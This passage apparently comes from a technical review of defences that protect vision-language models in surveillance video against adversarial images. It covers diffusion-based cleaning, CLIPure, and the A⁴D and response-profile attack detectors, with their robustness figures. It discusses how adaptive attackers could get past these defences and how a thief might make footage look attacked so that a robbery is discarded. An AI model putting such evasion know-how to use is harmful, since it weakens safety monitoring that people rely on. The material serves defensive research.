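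Wang and colleagues argue that this happens because a short cleaning turns the adversarial perturbation into something like Gaussian noise, which the trained models can tolerate. Part of their evidence is that the pixel changes left after cleaning have a bell-shaped distribution. This is weak evidence on its own, because the distribution doesn't show where each change is. An attacker could arrange changes with the same distribution so that they all shift the score in the same direction. More convincingly, the researchers also found that the encoder's features for cleaned images resemble its features for images with ordinary Gaussian noise.

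These results don't show that the models describe cleaned images correctly, because a reply can be polite and still miss a robbery. In the main experiments, the attack also targeted the model without the cleaning step, so the figures may overstate the protection against an attacker who knows about DiffPure. Such an attacker could include DiffPure's steps in the gradient calculation, which takes a lot of memory, or approximate them as in the rounding example.

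Another method, CLIPure, cleans CLIP's features instead of the pixels. Xu and Sun describe it as moving an image's features towards ones that are more probable for clean images. This should take less computation than redrawing every pixel. But CLIPure works on the single vector that represents the whole image, while an MLLM usually receives a vector for each patch, so CLIPure would suit a detector like VadCLIP better than one like VERA.

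### Detecting attacked images

A detector of attacks leaves the image alone and only raises a warning. AUROC here compares attacked images with clean ones.

*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) introduces A⁴D, a detector that relies on the shift in CLIP's features when an image is perturbed. A⁴D measures how well an image matches ten phrases such as "An image with corrupted pixels". It uses 200 clean images to learn how these ten scores normally vary, finds the direction in which they vary most, and scores a new image by its position along that direction.

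The researchers attacked four image classifiers with seven methods, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 for the methods that use one. On DeiT-Small, AUROC was 98.2% for PGD and 98.4% for AutoAttack, but only 77.3% for the Carlini-Wagner attack and 78.6% for DeepFool. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, AUROC was below 64% for both Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool. These two attacks search for the smallest change that causes an error, and their perturbations tend to follow the edges in the picture instead of looking like noise.

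Krakover and colleagues call the method zero-shot, but they chose its phrases by how well each worked on validation images. The choice matters a great deal, since the obvious phrase "A noisy image" hardly separated attacked images from clean ones. They did not test the method against an attacker who knows the phrases. They also did not test it on ordinary noise, so a detector that looks for "corrupted pixels" might repeatedly raise false alarms on night footage from a cheap camera.

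*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) compares each image with 70 phrases about ordinary things, such as animals, vehicles and food. It summarizes the match scores in 43 numbers, including how much the scores differ between related phrases and how much they change when the image is slightly shifted, blurred or adjusted in contrast. A small network, trained on clean and attacked images, turns these numbers into a warning score.

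They also tested an attacker who accounts for the detector. The table compares results for one type of CLIP encoder on two sets of small photographs. "Flow" is an attack that bends the image slightly instead of changing its brightness.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary attacker | CIFAR-10, attacker who knows the detector | STL-10, ordinary attacker | STL-10, attacker who knows the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
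| PGD | 98.9% | 82.4% | 98.0% | 86.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 99.6% | 78.6% | 98.2% | 81.4% |
| Flow | 99.9% | 76.9% | 99.5% | 84.1% |

The attacker's knowledge probably accounts for most of the drop, although the two experiments weren't set up identically. The detector is still far better than chance, and it did better than four detectors that measure distances between image features, which averaged between 65% and 75% against attackers who knew about them. But an attacker needs an altered image that both fools CLIP and avoids a warning, and the figures don't measure how many did both.

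A detector trained only on PGD generalized fairly well, with an AUROC of at least 90% on four other attacks, as long as the attacker didn't know about the detector.

False warnings would be a problem on video. In one test on CIFAR-10, the detector caught 92.9% of images attacked with PGD while flagging 5% of clean ones. LAVAD captions every sixteenth frame, or 6,750 frames an hour. At a 5% false-positive rate, the detector would raise nearly 340 false warnings an hour for each camera. Requiring several warnings in a row would reduce the number, but neighbouring frames look alike, so false warnings would probably also come in runs.

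### From photographs to surveillance video

| Defence | Extra work for each frame | Attacker who knows the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Robust encoder of the same size | None after training | Tested; the model keeps part of its performance |
| Random noise | Very little | Helps against averaging, but not full adaptation |
| Noise training with DiffPure | 50 or more passes through a diffusion model | Not in the main experiments |
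| A⁴D | 9 ms on a consumer graphics card | Not tested |
| Response profiles | 29 to 30 ms on a data-centre graphics card | Tested; AUROC of 77% to 86% |

The attack detectors are fast enough for video. LAVAD already takes about two seconds to process each frame, so another 30 milliseconds would hardly matter. DiffPure would need much more computation. LAVAD samples just under two frames per second of video, so 50 steps per frame would mean about 94 passes through the diffusion model for every second of video from each camera.

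A robust encoder adds no computation per frame, but the results for single images may not carry over to several frames. An attacker who can alter all 8 frames of a VERA window can change 8 times as many pixel values as in a single frame. FrameShield's training broke down at a budget of 1/255 on longer inputs, while training made the robust encoders resistant to 4/255 on single images. Tests on video are needed to measure how much of that resistance remains.

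Cleaning could also make frames inconsistent with each other. DiffPure uses random noise, so if it cleans each frame separately, it may restore the same wall slightly differently each time. An MLLM might treat the resulting flicker as movement, or as a change of light like the one that caused a false alarm in Kim and colleagues' car park video. Using the same noise for every frame might reduce the flicker but would also make the defence more predictable for an attacker.

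The more serious risk is that cleaning removes the anomaly. The diffusion model used by Wang and colleagues works at 256 by 256 pixels, so larger images have to be shrunk first. In a frame 1,080 pixels high, a person 100 pixels tall would become 24 pixels tall, and a hand 20 pixels wide would become 5 pixels wide. With the model's usual settings, 50 diffusion steps add noise of about 22 brightness levels relative to the picture, and 150 steps add about 66. Cleaning might therefore erase a bottle disappearing into a jacket. Wang and colleagues found that 500 steps or more visibly changed the content of their pictures.

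Stronger cleaning relies more on the patterns the diffusion model learned from natural images, so it can remove anomalies, which are by definition unusual. For example, the model might restore a blurred knife as part of a sleeve, because sleeves are more common. Brief events are especially vulnerable if they appear in only one or two sampled frames. Cleaning also can't recover an event that fell between the sampled frames.

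Attack detectors have a related weakness because they compare new images with clean ones. If an operator calibrates A⁴D on 200 uneventful frames from the same camera, it might flag smoke from an explosion as tampering. That does little harm if the warning goes to a person, who would check the footage and see the explosion. If the system instead discards flagged frames, it could throw away evidence of a crime, and a thief could hide a robbery by making the footage look attacked.
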